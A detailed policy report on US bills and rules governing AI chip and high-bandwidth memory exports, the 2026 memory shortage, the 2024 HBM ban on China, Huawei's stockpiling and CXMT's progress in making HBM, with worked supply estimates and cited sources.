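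Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues for clean energy, recruiting engineers and promoting innovation. Energy matters because a company without the electricity to run more chips gains nothing from a right to buy them. But new power stations would not produce more memory, and a company with enough power may still be waiting for chips.

The bill passed the Senate in 2025, but Congress dropped it from that year's final defence bill, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia lobbied for its removal with White House backing. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose the bill.

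### How the AI OVERWATCH Act differs

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would move the duty to certify from the exporter to the government. BIS would have to send each licence application to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it. Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution against the sale, though the president could veto the resolution.

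BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not make AI chips less available to Americans. This includes certifying that major components "such as high-bandwidth memory" are plentiful enough to meet all American demand. The supply tests in GAIN and the January rule do not mention memory.

Taken literally, this test would block almost every export during a shortage. The H200's memory was sold out for 2026, so BIS could hardly have certified that there was enough. It would block even the 700,000 H200s Nvidia already had in stock, although exporting them would use no new memory.

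The bill does not set a price at which to measure demand. If the price of HBM rises far enough, enough buyers will drop out that the remaining demand equals supply. BIS could then argue that everyone willing to pay that price has enough. Counting orders at current prices would be a stricter test, although buyers who expect rationing may order more than they need.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Banks introduced in April, has a softer test. BIS would have to certify that a licence will not harm the American defence industrial base, including the availability of chips and of components such as HBM. The test applies to each licence's own effect, so a licence to export Nvidia's old stock could pass if Americans did not want those chips. A licence for a new production run of H200s would be much harder to approve.

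The Senate text also bans the most powerful chips outright. The ban starts at a TPP of 21,000, or at a performance density of 21 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. The H200 falls below both limits, but the ban would cover the B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. Lower limits apply to chips that first go on sale after 1 January 2026, which would make it harder for Nvidia to design another chip for China.

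| | GAIN AI Act | OVERWATCH, House text | OVERWATCH, Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who certifies | The exporter, to BIS | BIS, to Congress | BIS, to Congress |
| Supply test | No American backlog and no foreseeable loss of production capacity | Enough HBM and other major components for all American demand | No harm to the availability of chips or components |
| Price | No better terms for foreign buyers | No rule | No rule |
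| Countries | Countries on two Commerce lists, Hong Kong and Macau | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Maduro | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and others the State Department names |
| Most powerful chips | Licence possible | Licence possible after a pause | Banned |

Both OVERWATCH texts define China to include Hong Kong and Macau. They would also cancel existing licences and pause new ones until 14 days after the Commerce Department sends Congress a national strategy. Neither sets a deadline for the strategy, so the department could prolong the pause by delaying it.

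The sponsors' main argument is about security. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance*, Representative Keith Self argues that chips used to train advanced AI models can also power military targeting and mass surveillance. His argument supports refusing a sale even when there are enough chips for everyone, whereas GAIN would allow many sales once American buyers had the chips they wanted.

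### Chip provisions in the defence bill

Senators planned in July to add OVERWATCH to the defence bill and shortened OVERWATCH's ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. They also planned to add the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking of exported chips. The technology industry opposed all three bills.

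On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the three bills, according to Faisal. Criticism of Nvidia's compliance with export law helped win support for the package, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. It becomes law only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

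Banks's summary, carried by WBIW, describes these main effects of OVERWATCH in the defence bill:

- It extends the ban on sending the most advanced chips to countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- BIS has to license exports of less advanced chips individually, with no blanket approvals.
- Before approving them, the Commerce Department has to certify to Congress that the exports will not undermine American supply or divert global foundry capacity.

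The summary mentions foundries but not memory. If the final wording is the same, memory would be less clearly protected than in either earlier text, because memory factories are not foundries in the ordinary sense. BIS could still count a loss of HBM as undermining American supply, but it would not have to check memory separately.

The Trump administration has shown less interest in restricting older chips. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Banks presents the bill as writing the president's existing policy into law. The bill would still allow H200 sales, and the main change would be that BIS had to justify each licence to Congress.

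### The shortage of ordinary memory

Data centres will use between 50 and 70 percent of all the memory chips made in 2026, according to estimates cited by CSIS. They need HBM for AI chips and ordinary DRAM for the rest of the server. That leaves less for other products, and prices have risen:

- **Computers.** Dell expected to raise the prices of its personal computers by 15 to 20 percent going into 2026. Lenovo also planned increases.
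- **Phones.** Apple raised prices on several devices in June. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited a forecast of 22 percent fewer phones under $400 through 2027 in a July letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026).
- **Cars.** S&P Global predicted in December 2025 that DRAM for vehicles could double in price by the end of 2027, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).
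- **Telecommunications.** Ericsson reported higher costs for its mobile base stations.
- **Graphics cards.** Their prices had soared by November because of tight DRAM supply, according to Hively (2026), in *There Is No End In Sight For The GPU Supply Problem*.

DRAM makes up as much as 30 percent of the input costs of phones and laptops, so a doubling of DRAM prices could raise those costs by as much as 30 percent. The effect is proportionally largest for cheap phones, because an extra $30 for memory is 15 percent of the price of a $200 phone but only 3 percent of the price of a $1,000 one.

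Carmakers cannot quickly change suppliers because they need a long time to test and approve a new part. A carmaker that can afford a higher price for memory may still lose production if the approved part does not arrive.

### The industry letter and pressure from Congress

On 3 June 2026 nine trade associations asked Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to address the shortage. Four represent internet and telecommunications companies, two represent medical device makers, two represent retailers and one represents carmakers. NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026) contains seven requests, of which CSIS highlights five:

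- Support more memory factories in the United States and allied countries.
- Use trade and investment deals to strengthen supply chains.
- Ensure that memory capacity serves every part of the market, including consumer goods and manufacturing.
- Consider how the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, could help.
- Remove regulations that hold back memory production.

The other two are faster approval for products that manufacturers redesign to use different memory, and close monitoring of the market.

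Only the request to serve every part of the market would directly change who receives existing memory. The associations do not say whether they want a formal quota, an agreement with memory makers or something weaker. New factories would avoid the need for any of these, but they will take years.

Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, emphasising the car industry, urged the administration to press Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix to put American demand for memory first. John Moolenaar and George Whitesides, House members from opposite parties, acknowledged that AI's growth had contributed to the memory shortage but opposed buying Chinese memory (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick*, 2026).

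Khanna blamed the administration for putting new factories at risk. He asked whether the Commerce Department had delayed CHIPS Act money for SK Hynix and Samsung, or planned to demand shares in the companies in return. He cited a $458 million grant towards SK Hynix's plant in Indiana and $4.74 billion towards Samsung's factories in Texas. The Indiana plant is for HBM and the Texas factories are for logic chips, so paying these grants on time would do little directly to increase the supply of memory for laptops and phones. However, uncertainty about subsidies could discourage other memory projects.

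### The memory makers' reply

The memory makers oppose federal intervention in the shortage, according to CSIS. SEMI, a trade association for more than 3,000 companies in the chip supply chain, argued against intervention in a letter to four cabinet secretaries on 1 July. SEMI's *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026) warns against "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions" and argues that new investment and long-term contracts are already addressing the shortage.

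SEMI asks for help that would leave those decisions to companies. It wants Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories beyond 2026, the government to speed up permits, and buyers hurt by high prices to get temporary tax relief. SEMI's members would benefit from much of this help.

The warning about distortion applies most strongly to price caps. A cap would encourage buyers to order more memory while reducing the profit makers could earn from building factories. Overriding contracts could also slow construction, because customers would be less willing to pay deposits for future memory if the government could take it.

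SEMI's reassurance about supply is weaker, because it expects memory output to grow by 19 percent a year, while the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group expects demand to grow by 50 to 60 percent in 2027. SEMI also acknowledges that moving wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM will further reduce supply for laptops and phones. New investment may eventually end the shortage, but until then the highest bidders will receive most of the memory.

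### What an order for more DRAM would do

Suppose the government ordered memory makers to produce more ordinary DRAM while the number of wafers stayed the same. Each extra DRAM wafer would then have to come from HBM. If a share *h* of wafers goes to HBM and the government wants DRAM output to rise by a fraction *g*, HBM output falls by

*g* × (1 − *h*) ÷ *h*

In the earlier example of a plant with 100 wafers, 30 went to HBM and 70 to ordinary DRAM. An order to raise DRAM output by 10 percent would move 7 wafers and cut HBM output by 7 ÷ 30, or 23 percent. The percentage loss would be larger if HBM started with a smaller share. If only 20 wafers went to HBM, the same order would move 8 wafers and cut HBM output by 40 percent.

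The effect on AI chips depends on how much ordinary DRAM each gigabyte of HBM displaces. At Micron's ratio of three to one for HBM3E, the arithmetic for a million laptops with 16 gigabytes each is

- 16 million gigabytes of DRAM ÷ 3 ≈ 5.3 million gigabytes of HBM
- 5.3 million gigabytes ÷ 192 gigabytes per B200 ≈ 28,000 B200s

That is less than 1 percent of Nvidia's Blackwell backlog at the end of 2025, so a small order would not severely reduce AI production. An order large enough to supply tens of millions of computers and phones would reduce it much more. Supplying ten million laptops would divert the memory needed for about 280,000 B200s.

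These figures also help explain why the market favours AI. The wafers used to make one H200's memory could supply memory for 26 laptops. An H200 sells for $27,000, or about $1,040 for each laptop's worth of memory, which is as much as many complete laptops cost. Part of the H200's price pays for logic and packaging, but AI companies can still outbid computer makers for memory by a wide margin.

In practice the exchange would be less exact. Factories would need time to change production, and some equipment for stacking HBM would stand idle. Makers could also preserve some HBM production by converting more flash capacity.

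A production order would not ensure that the extra DRAM reached carmakers or phone makers, because cloud companies could buy it for their servers. The government would also have to reserve it for particular buyers. The US government would have limited direct power over production, because Samsung and SK Hynix are South Korean and Micron makes less than 2 percent of its memory in the United States. It would probably need South Korea's cooperation, which may be why the trade associations mentioned trade deals.

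### Which American buyers would benefit

GAIN and OVERWATCH favour companies that buy AI chips for data centres. Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s in early 2026, and the wafers used for their memory could have produced enough ordinary DRAM for 6.6 million laptops. But if an export ban had prevented the production of those H200s, Nvidia would have wanted the memory for Blackwells, and companies such as Dell and Ford that buy ordinary DRAM would have been no better off.

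GAIN would help small AI companies more than OVERWATCH would, because it would let them buy any quantity on the same terms as a foreign customer. They would still need the money within weeks. If several American buyers wanted the same chips, GAIN would forbid officials from choosing who gets them, so Nvidia could favour its largest customers.

Both bills would also help large cloud companies expand abroad. GAIN and the two earlier OVERWATCH texts would exempt "trusted" American companies from some licence requirements for data centres outside the countries of concern. Such a company could keep up to half of its computing power outside the United States. Chips under American control could therefore count towards the bills' aims without adding to computing power in the United States.

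Moreno's request favours carmakers. The trade associations want a larger share for several industries, including medical devices and telecommunications, but those industries would compete for any memory the government reserved, because a wafer reserved for one cannot also supply another. Their needs also differ. Phone makers need large volumes, while carmakers need specific parts they have already approved. SEMI's approach leaves allocation to prices and contracts, which favours cloud companies until supply catches up with demand.

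Helping one group of buyers could also hurt another. If memory makers moved wafers from HBM to ordinary DRAM, American AI companies would have less HBM, and BIS would find it harder to certify exports under the earlier OVERWATCH texts. Producing more HBM would make certification easier but leave less ordinary DRAM for cars and phones.

### Government action by December 2026

The government has protected American AI companies more than it has protected other memory buyers. The January conditions on chip exports are in force, and the defence bill would also require certification of supply to Congress. As of early December, the federal government appears to have issued no order on memory production, allocation or prices since the letters.

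The CHIPS Act is the main federal support for memory supply and includes more than $6 billion for Micron's factories in Idaho and New York. With this and other support, Micron aims to make 10 percent of its memory in the United States within the next decade. That could make American supply more secure in the long term, but it does not settle who should receive the memory available in 2027.

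## The 2024 ban on selling high-bandwidth memory to China

The bills before Congress deal with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that American companies need. The Biden administration had already banned most sales of HBM to China in December 2024, but it did so to stop Chinese companies from building their own advanced AI chips.

CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that Chinese firms could still buy HBM in huge volumes under the earlier controls. Huawei, which designs the Ascend line of AI chips, bought its memory from the same three makers as Nvidia, mainly from Samsung.

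### What the rule covers

The ban is part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which BIS announced on 2 December 2024. Memory makers had until 31 December to comply. The rule requires a licence to send China any HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, where

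memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack ÷ area of the stack

BIS does not list the area of any product. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* assumes 100 to 125 square millimetres. Tom's Hardware's *HBM3 Spec Reaches 819 GBps of Bandwidth and 64GB of Capacity* gives the top bandwidth of HBM2E, the generation before HBM3, as 460 gigabytes per second. Its density is therefore between

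- 460 ÷ 125 ≈ 3.7
- 460 ÷ 100 = 4.6

The same method gives these results for the neighbouring generations:

| Generation | Top bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Density at 125 mm² | Density at 100 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 410 | 3.28 | 4.1 |
| HBM2E | 460 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 6.6 | 8.2 |

All of them are well above the threshold of 2, and BIS wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. An HBM2E stack would escape the rule only if it covered 230 square millimetres, about twice its assumed size.

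BIS measured bandwidth density, meaning bandwidth per unit of area, rather than total bandwidth so that chip designers could not get around the rule by using more, smaller stacks. A stack with half the bandwidth and half the area has the same density. The rule also covers memory that does not follow the industry's HBM standards if its bandwidth density is high enough.

By default, BIS refuses licences for sales to Chinese companies and grants them for sales to foreign companies' operations in China. The ban also applies to Chinese companies' operations abroad. For example, CSIS notes that Huawei cannot buy the memory through a subsidiary in Vietnam.

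Most of the affected memory is South Korean, so BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule to control it. Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China* notes that South Korea was not among the 33 countries BIS exempted from parts of the December package. But that exemption applies to chipmaking machines, so being on the list would not have let Samsung keep selling HBM to China.

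### Exceptions for older memory and foreign-owned plants

The rule requires a licence for memory starting at 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, but memory below 3.3 can qualify for an exception. CSIS instead describes 3.3 as the point at which the ban begins. Officials told CSIS that they meant to let sales of HBM2, a type introduced in 2016, continue under strict checks. The Next Platform puts HBM2 at about 3.1, which would qualify. The fastest HBM2 in the table would qualify only if its stacks were close to 125 square millimetres. HBM2E does not qualify at either size.

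To use the exception, a memory maker from the United States or a listed allied country has to meet several conditions:

- It sells directly to the company that designed the chip, without a distributor.
- It ships the memory directly to the plant that will package the chip.
- That plant is not a site in China that also makes advanced chips.
- The finished chip is below the performance limits for controlled AI chips.

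A Chinese-owned packaging plant must also send the finished chips back to the memory maker, which counts the stacks inside them. If the memory maker shipped 10,000 stacks and more than 100 are missing, it must resolve the discrepancy before delivering the chips or sending more memory. If it cannot, it must report the case to BIS within 60 days.

BIS also gave foreign companies time to rearrange their supply chains. Until 31 December 2026, a temporary general licence lets companies based outside China and other restricted countries send HBM to those countries for work such as assembly and testing, if the final product is for customers elsewhere (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*).

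The ban's most important limit is that it excludes memory inside finished processors. BIS considered its controls on finished chips sufficient for that memory. At the time, those controls still allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, which used HBM3, and Samsung supplied some of that memory. South Korea's trade ministry reassured Korean companies that they could reduce the impact by switching to forms of export the rule allowed.

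The H200 licences made this exclusion more significant. Nvidia delivered few of the 879,868 chips that BIS approved for China, but if all of them were H200s, they would contain about 5.3 million stacks of HBM3E. Those stacks would add to China's computing power without helping Huawei make chips. AI Frontiers argues that the case for selling H200s depends on a strict HBM ban, because American chips can hold back Huawei only if Huawei cannot make enough competitive chips itself.

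### The rush to buy before the deadline

Chinese companies had plenty of warning. According to AI Frontiers, the US government signalled the ban for nine months before announcing it, and buyers then had four more weeks until the compliance date.

The most detailed account of what they bought comes from Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report. Its figures can seem to conflict with those of other publications, but they mostly count different things:

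| Stacks | Source | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Patel and colleagues | Samsung's direct sales to China between the announcement and the deadline |
| 11.4 million | Patel and colleagues | All of Samsung's direct sales, including the 7 million |
| 13 million | Patel and colleagues | The 11.4 million plus memory from other suppliers and channels |
| 6 million | AI Frontiers | Stacks that Huawei and Baidu bought from Samsung before the final month |

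The totals are consistent when Samsung's direct sales are counted separately. Samsung directly sold 4.4 million stacks (11.4 − 7) before the final month, and other suppliers and channels provided 1.6 million (13 − 11.4). These add up to the 6 million that AI Frontiers credits entirely to Samsung. The breakdown by Patel and colleagues is the better guide to who supplied the memory. Their 1.6 million may include some stacks that arrived after the deadline, so some of the 6 million may not have been early purchases.

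Epoch AI also estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in December 2024, worth about $1.4 billion, or $200 each. That was almost as much as all makers earned from HBM in an average month of 2024, about $1.5 billion. Samsung had memory to sell because it had failed to win much business from Western AI chip designers.

### How many chips the stockpile could supply

Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks of HBM, so the stockpile would be enough for

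13 million ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million chips

Patel and colleagues and AI Frontiers both give this figure. It assumes that every chip works after packaging, yet AI Frontiers assumes a packaging yield of 70 percent when it estimates China's later production. At the same yield, the stockpile would supply

1.6 million × 0.7 ≈ 1.1 million chips

More than half of this was sold in the four weeks before the deadline. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025, including 653,000 of the 910C. At a yield of 70 percent, those 910Cs would use about 7.5 million stacks, only slightly more than Samsung sold to China in the final month. Chinese companies were therefore able to buy enough memory during the grace period for most of a year of Huawei's production.

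The day after the announcement, ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* asked whether stockpiling had already made the new rules partly obsolete. For 2025 it largely had, but stockpiles run out, and Patel and colleagues expected an HBM shortage to limit Chinese production by the end of that year. Stockpiled memory also becomes outdated. Even with a faster logic die, Huawei could not make an old HBM stack deliver data as quickly as the HBM3E in an H200.

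### Whether memory or logic limited Huawei

A memory ban reduces Huawei's output only if Huawei has logic dies it could otherwise have used. Patel and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that Huawei would have more than enough dies. It had stockpiled dies made by TSMC, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, was expanding. They calculated that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of Ascend dies, and estimated its total advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026.

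They were much less optimistic about China's memory supply. They expected CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. At eight stacks each, that is enough for 250,000 910Cs, though their own estimate was up to 300,000. With enough memory to match its logic dies, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs.

China's requests in trade talks support this view. Chinese negotiators asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines. This is not proof, because negotiators also consider what they are likely to get, but HBM would have been an odd priority if logic dies had been Huawei's main problem.

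However, the gap between 300,000 and 5 million is too large for the ban alone to explain. Five million 910Cs would need 40 million stacks of HBM. Nvidia's entire backlog of 3.6 million Blackwells at the end of 2025 needed about 29 million, though of a newer and larger type. By then four American designers were taking almost all of the world's HBM. Even without the ban, Huawei would have had to outbid them for a huge amount of memory.

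The effect of the ban can be separated from these other limits by comparing two cases:

chips lost to the ban = (smaller of *L* and *M*₀) − (smaller of *L* and *M*₁)

Here *L* is the number of chips Huawei's logic dies allow, *M*₀ is the number its memory would allow without a ban, and *M*₁ is the number with one. Suppose Huawei could have bought 13 million stacks a year without a ban, as many as in the whole stockpile, and has CXMT's 2 million with one. If every package works, *M*₀ is about 1.6 million and *M*₁ is 250,000.

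| Chips that logic allows | Output without the ban | Output with the ban | Chips lost to the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 250,000 | 750,000 |
| 5 million | 1.6 million | 250,000 | 1.4 million |

Some reports had put Huawei's output at only 200,000 chips, the figure in the first row, which Patel and colleagues consider far too low. If logic had limited Huawei to that number, the ban would have made no difference. In the last row, Huawei has enough logic dies for 5 million chips but loses only 1.4 million to the ban, because the world shortage would have kept it from buying memory for the rest even without the ban.

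### What has happened to Chinese production

Later estimates of China's own memory supply are higher. In February 2026 AI Frontiers guessed that Chinese makers would produce about 7 million units of HBM that year, enough for roughly 600,000 AI chips at a yield of 70 percent. It calls these units dies, but the arithmetic works only if they are complete stacks:

7 million ÷ 8 × 0.7 ≈ 610,000 chips

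Patel and colleagues expected 2 million stacks, which would supply only 175,000 on the same assumptions. AI Frontiers describes its estimate as highly uncertain. The difference between the two forecasts, made five months apart, is larger than most other uncertainties about Huawei's output. Under either forecast, Chinese memory makers could not have replaced the foreign supply that Huawei had built up in 2024.

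Patel and colleagues also predicted that Nvidia and AMD would face practically no Chinese competition once the stockpile ran out. That prediction was too strong. *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese designer, was supplying 100,000 processors that year to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, twice as many as before. Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, were larger suppliers to ByteDance. ByteDance had also received processors that Iluvatar had meant to use itself, which suggests that customers wanted more chips than the industry could make.

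Part of the error may come from the forecast's assumption that no foreign HBM would get through. Some foreign memory has reportedly reached China since the ban took effect. Chinese designers may also have used their stockpiles more slowly than Patel and colleagues expected, or CXMT may have produced more. Huawei says its Ascend 950 series will use two memory technologies of its own, but has not said who makes them or where.

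### Higher prices for Chinese AI chips

Reuters found that prices had risen for both old and new processors. The 950DT, Huawei's most advanced model, was due to go on sale in the last quarter of 2026.

| Chip | Earlier price | Price in September 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 90,000 yuan in January | More than 110,000 yuan | At least 22% |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | About 60,000 yuan in January | More than 80,000 yuan | At least 33% |
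| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Quoted to customers in July | More than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) | 20–50% |
| Cambricon 690 (provisional name) | Quoted to customers in July | Not reported | 20–30% |

The figures come from three unnamed people, who blamed the rising cost of HBM and said Chinese buyers typically pay several times as much for it as buyers elsewhere. None of the companies commented.

The ban explains why Chinese companies pay more than others, but it had already been in force for a year and a half by the summer of 2026, so it cannot by itself explain why prices rose so quickly then. The worldwide shortage is a more likely cause. China Daily's *Phone prices jump amid AI chip supply squeeze* (2026) reports that memory costs have increased five to seven times since early 2025.

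The ban and the shortage also make each other worse. If the world price of a stack doubles from $200 to $400, and Chinese buyers pay three times the world price throughout, the memory for an eight-stack chip costs a designer outside China $1,600 more and a Chinese designer $4,800 more. In this example, the ban triples the effect of the shortage on the Chinese designer.

The 910C's price rose by about 20,000 yuan, or $3,000. If memory costs caused the whole increase, each of the chip's eight memory stacks had become about $370 more expensive. But other causes probably contributed. Beijing was pressing companies to replace Nvidia products with Chinese ones, and American controls on finished chips had removed much of the foreign competition. A designer with more orders than it can fill can raise its prices even if its costs stay the same.

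American restrictions on Nvidia's chips gave Huawei customers, while the memory ban limited how many of them it could supply. Higher prices offset some of the revenue Huawei loses by selling fewer chips, but they do not give its customers more computing power.

### Did the ban help American buyers?

The Next Platform welcomed the ban mainly because it would leave more memory for Nvidia, AMD and other designers. American designers did take a larger share of the world's HBM in 2025, but most of the benefit could not have been immediate. Western designers had bought little of Samsung's HBM, and the older stacks that China had been buying do not work in an H200 or B200, which needs HBM3E. Samsung would first have had to switch that production capacity to newer memory and get its customers' approval for it.

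The rush before the deadline may even have delayed that change. Samsung had a strong reason to make and sell as much older HBM as it could in late 2024, and it could not use those wafers for anything else. By 2026, when memory was sold out, each wafer that no longer went into HBM for Huawei was more valuable to other buyers. A ban on components can protect American supply because it applies before anyone has committed the memory to a particular chip, although BIS did not design this ban for that purpose.

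### Proposals to tighten the ban

The simplest proposal, from AI Frontiers, is for future controls to take effect with almost no warning, even if some allied governments have not agreed to them. By enforcing the ban on the day of its announcement, BIS could have stopped sales of up to 7 million stacks, enough for 875,000 910Cs before packaging losses. The actual reduction would have been smaller, because Chinese companies expecting no grace period would have bought more in the preceding months. To prevent those purchases too, officials would have had to keep the plan secret, which is difficult while they are negotiating with South Korea and Japan.

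BIS said the notice period would give companies time to classify their products and prepare to comply. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, also stressed the need to work with allies so that China could not buy from Japan, South Korea or Europe what American companies were forbidden to sell. But BIS could act on HBM without South Korea's agreement, so the case for a long consultation was weaker for memory than for machines made by companies in allied countries.

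Other proposals concern enforcement. Patel and colleagues want closer cooperation with South Korea and more work by intelligence agencies to trace illegal sales. AI Frontiers recommends investigating suspected violations and warning memory and packaging companies about suspicious orders. It also supports using fines to reward whistleblowers, as senators from both parties proposed in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, and asks Congress to approve $303 million for BIS, a 60 percent increase in the agency's budget. CSIS notes that only a few hundred BIS employees oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so exporters have to do much of the work of checking buyers.

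AI Frontiers also recommends that BIS regularly review what Chinese companies can mass-produce and base its limits on that rather than on the best American technology. This makes sense for a component ban, which becomes less effective as Chinese production grows. If CXMT could supply 40 million good stacks a year, Huawei would no longer need Samsung's memory even for 5 million 910Cs. Both AI Frontiers and SemiAnalysis therefore also recommend stricter controls on CXMT and its equipment.

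### Objections from South Korea, China and others

South Korean companies had the most to lose, but their public reaction was mild. About 20 percent of Samsung's HBM exports reportedly went to China. A company official said only that Samsung was reviewing the situation and would cooperate with the relevant agencies. SK Hynix sold most of its HBM to American customers and could not meet their demand, so it expected little effect. The trade ministry called the overall impact on Korean companies minor.

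The timing made the ban easier to accept. Samsung earned about $1.4 billion from the final rush of sales, and memory was soon in short supply worldwide. If there had been a surplus of HBM, Samsung would have had much more trouble replacing its Chinese customers, and the South Korean government might have objected more strongly.

Another objection, one of principle, is that the foreign direct product rule makes other countries follow American policy. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) describes the rule as forcing them into "de facto compliance." South Korea has not necessarily suffered from this, though. In discussing the equipment rules in the same package, CSIS suggests that South Korea might prefer being bound by American law to adopting its own controls, because that would give China less reason to retaliate against it.

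China retaliated against the wider set of US chip controls by cutting off supplies of rare earth minerals and magnets, according to Patel and colleagues. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to allow some Nvidia sales again to get those supplies moving. The ban on components could therefore be bargained away too, especially since Chinese negotiators have asked specifically for high-bandwidth memory.

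The Next Platform objects that the ban can only delay China, which is large and rich enough to develop its own HBM. Supporters of the ban largely accept this, but they place more value on the delay. In 2026 the ban was still making memory scarcer and more expensive for Huawei than for Nvidia, and how long that continues depends mostly on how quickly CXMT can expand.

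## China's own memory production and the controls on its machinery

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), founded in 2016, is now the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, with 10 percent of global revenue. It grew by selling ordinary memory to Chinese companies such as Xiaomi and Lenovo, according to a news story on the industry forum SemiWiki. The American ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will limit Chinese AI chips until CXMT or another Chinese company can make enough HBM. The United States therefore also restricts the machines needed to make it.

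### Chinese HBM in late 2026

According to AI Frontiers, in February 2026 CXMT was making HBM2, which South Korean companies first produced in 2016. It had skipped the next generation and was developing HBM3. Later that year, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's H200.

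CXMT's HBM3E does not yet match foreign products. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) summarises a Reuters report of 28 October based on two unnamed people. They said only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's output worked, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. At a 25 percent yield, CXMT would need 2.8 times as many wafers as SK Hynix for the same number of good units. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, and it will probably cost more than comparable foreign memory.

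CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to start limited production of HBM3E by the end of the year. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, links the decision to start production to China's memory shortage. No Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November, according to Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT could begin mass-producing HBM3E in 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*).

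CXMT's product is named as if it were one generation behind the leading makers' HBM4, but it performs like HBM3, which is about two generations behind. In February, AI Frontiers put the gap at three to four years, which still seems reasonable given that performance and the fact that the product has not reached volume production.

According to Downing, Huawei is now shipping the own-brand HBM it announced in September 2025 but still hasn't named its source. AI Frontiers thought CXMT might make most of it, or Huawei might make it with partners. Some of the DRAM dies could also be foreign, from the 2024 stockpile or smuggling. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it. SemiAnalysis believes this trade has stopped. Huawei's supply can grow with investment if the memory is made in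 China, but will run out if it comes from the stockpile.

### Testing the forecast of 7 million stacks

In February AI Frontiers forecast that Chinese companies would make about 7 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for about 600,000 AI chips. It called the stacks "dies", but 7 million single dies would be enough for only about 77,000 chips.

Later reports make it possible to check whether CXMT had enough wafers for 7 million stacks. Wccftech's *China's Largest Memory Manufacturer CXMT Plans to Allocate a Large Chunk* cites a Korean report that the company planned to use about 60,000 wafers, 20 percent of its output, for HBM3. This must be a monthly figure, because ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?* estimates CXMT's total capacity at 300,000 wafers a month. If each die covers 125 square millimetres, a wafer has room for about 500, and

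stacks per month = 60,000 × 500 × yield ÷ 8

| Yield | Stacks per month | Months needed for 7 million stacks | AI chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 940,000 | 7.5 | 980,000 |
| 40% | 1.5 million | 4.7 | 1.6 million |
| 70% | 2.6 million | 2.7 | 2.8 million |

The last column assumes eight stacks per chip and a packaging yield of 70 percent. The yield in the first column has to cover every loss in making the memory, including stacking. If the reported 20 to 30 percent covers only the DRAM dies, output would be lower.

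CXMT therefore had enough wafers to reach 7 million stacks even at a poor yield, but only by using all 60,000 a month for most of the year. CXMT was not in volume production by late November, so the forecast was almost certainly too high, unless Huawei has a large, unidentified Chinese supplier. Even the 2 million stacks that SemiAnalysis expected from CXMT now look optimistic.

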